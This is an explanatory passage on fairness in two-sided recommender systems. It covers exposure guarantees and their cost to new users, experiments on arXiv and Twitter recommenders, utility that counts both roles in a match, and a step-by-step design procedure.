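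Greenwood and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of viewers with opposite preferences. The worst-off viewer loses least when the groups are the same size, and loses more as one group comes to dominate. They therefore advise applying a guarantee across a whole site instead of separately within groups of like-minded viewers.

### Viewers whose preferences the site doesn't know

A guarantee can harm new users the most. For example, half of a site's recruiters might value candidates A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the other half at 0.05, 0.1 and 1. A fifth of the recruiters in each half are new, so the site uses the average values for them, which are 0.525 for A and C and 0.1 for B.

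Under the full guarantee, the site must show B to somebody. A and C gain more from an established recruiter known to value them at 1 than from a new one estimated to value them at 0.525. The site therefore always shows B to the new recruiters, who would all rather see A or C.

| Average value to recruiters | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Established recruiters | 1 | 0.68 |
| New recruiters | 0.525 | 0.10 |
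| New recruiters, if the site knew their preferences | 1 | 0.56 |

Without the guarantee, new recruiters lose a little under half of what they could have had because of the site's lack of information. The loss rises to 82% with the guarantee. Greenwood and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind, a site without a guarantee can keep the loss to at most half, but under a full guarantee the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

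Their experiment produced less alarming results. They built a recommender for computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv, where readers and authors are both researchers. It estimated readers' interests by comparing the wording of their earlier papers with that of 14,307 papers from 2020. With no guarantee, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone.

In samples of 500 readers and 200 papers, the worst-off reader lost little under guarantees of up to about 90% of the maximum. Above that level the loss rose steeply, and it was larger when all the readers worked on similar topics.

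The researchers also treated a tenth of the readers as new. These readers did badly even without a guarantee, and adding one didn't, on average, increase the harm from not knowing their interests. This result describes only the average, and Greenwood and colleagues urge designers to measure the effects on individual users.

Guarantees reduce user utility more when a site shows each user several items, as most sites do. *Equity by Design?* tested this on films, Amazon products and simulated data. With one recommendation per user, even the full guarantee barely reduced average user utility, but with ten the reduction was 15–25%, because the extra places have to go to weaker matches and each one adds to the loss.

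In simulated sales with limited stock, moderate guarantees often raised the share of items sold because fewer buyers tried to buy products that had sold out. Something similar may apply to people, since a popular candidate can take only one job. Bied and colleagues note that their ranking ignores this. If it sends many job seekers to the same vacancy, each one's chance of being hired may be lower than the model predicted.

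### Counting both roles at once

A guarantee of exposure counts only what a person gains by appearing on other people's pages. Omar may appear on few pages but make plenty of connections from his own. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, add the two together:

$$u_i=\sum_j\mu_{ij}\,(e_{ij}+e_{ji}),$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the value of a match between $i$ and $j$, $e_{ij}$ is how prominently $i$ sees $j$, and $e_{ji}$ is how prominently $j$ sees $i$.

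The site then maximizes a sum that gives more weight to gains for people with low utility. If it adds up the logarithms of people's utilities, for example, raising one person's utility from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 10 to 20. Maximizing such a sum ensures that no other ranking could give more to some worst-off share of users, such as the bottom 10%, without giving less to another such share, such as the bottom half.

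Requiring equal utility gives no such protection. If one member has no possible match, the only way to make everyone equal is to give everyone nothing. Do and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty for inequality can make every user worse off.

Their method still requires a hard choice about how much to favour the worst off. They tested it on about 13,000 Twitter users, recommending people who were likely to follow each other. The strongest setting they report raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but it cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400. For each unit the worst-off tenth gained, everyone else together lost about 67. Milder settings reduced the total far less, and at the same total they gave the worst off more utility than a penalty for inequality did. Like any method that adds up utilities, theirs assumes that the value of one person's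 matches can be compared with the value of another's.

### A procedure for both sides

1. Name who gains and who loses on each side. For job notifications, this includes the people who hear early, the people who don't, and the employers. Then look at pairs of groups, as Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, propose. If a site shows 100 well-paid and 100 badly paid jobs, half of them to women, both kinds of job get equal exposure even if women see only 20 of the well-paid ones.
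2. Choose a condition for each side. Candidates who compete for a place need scores that don't undervalue their group against rivals on the same page. If some would otherwise never appear, consider guaranteeing them exposure. Viewers need a minimum quality of service, and a check that no group loses much compared with the best the site could show it. If recruiters' prejudice or job seekers' false beliefs affect the recorded outcome, change the outcome or the product before relying on calibration.
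3. Simulate each correction and measure the other side. Count how many people in each group lose a place as well as the change in total outcomes, and report new users separately. If one side's gain comes at the other's expense, first check whether the limit that forces the choice, such as a fixed number of notifications, is really necessary.
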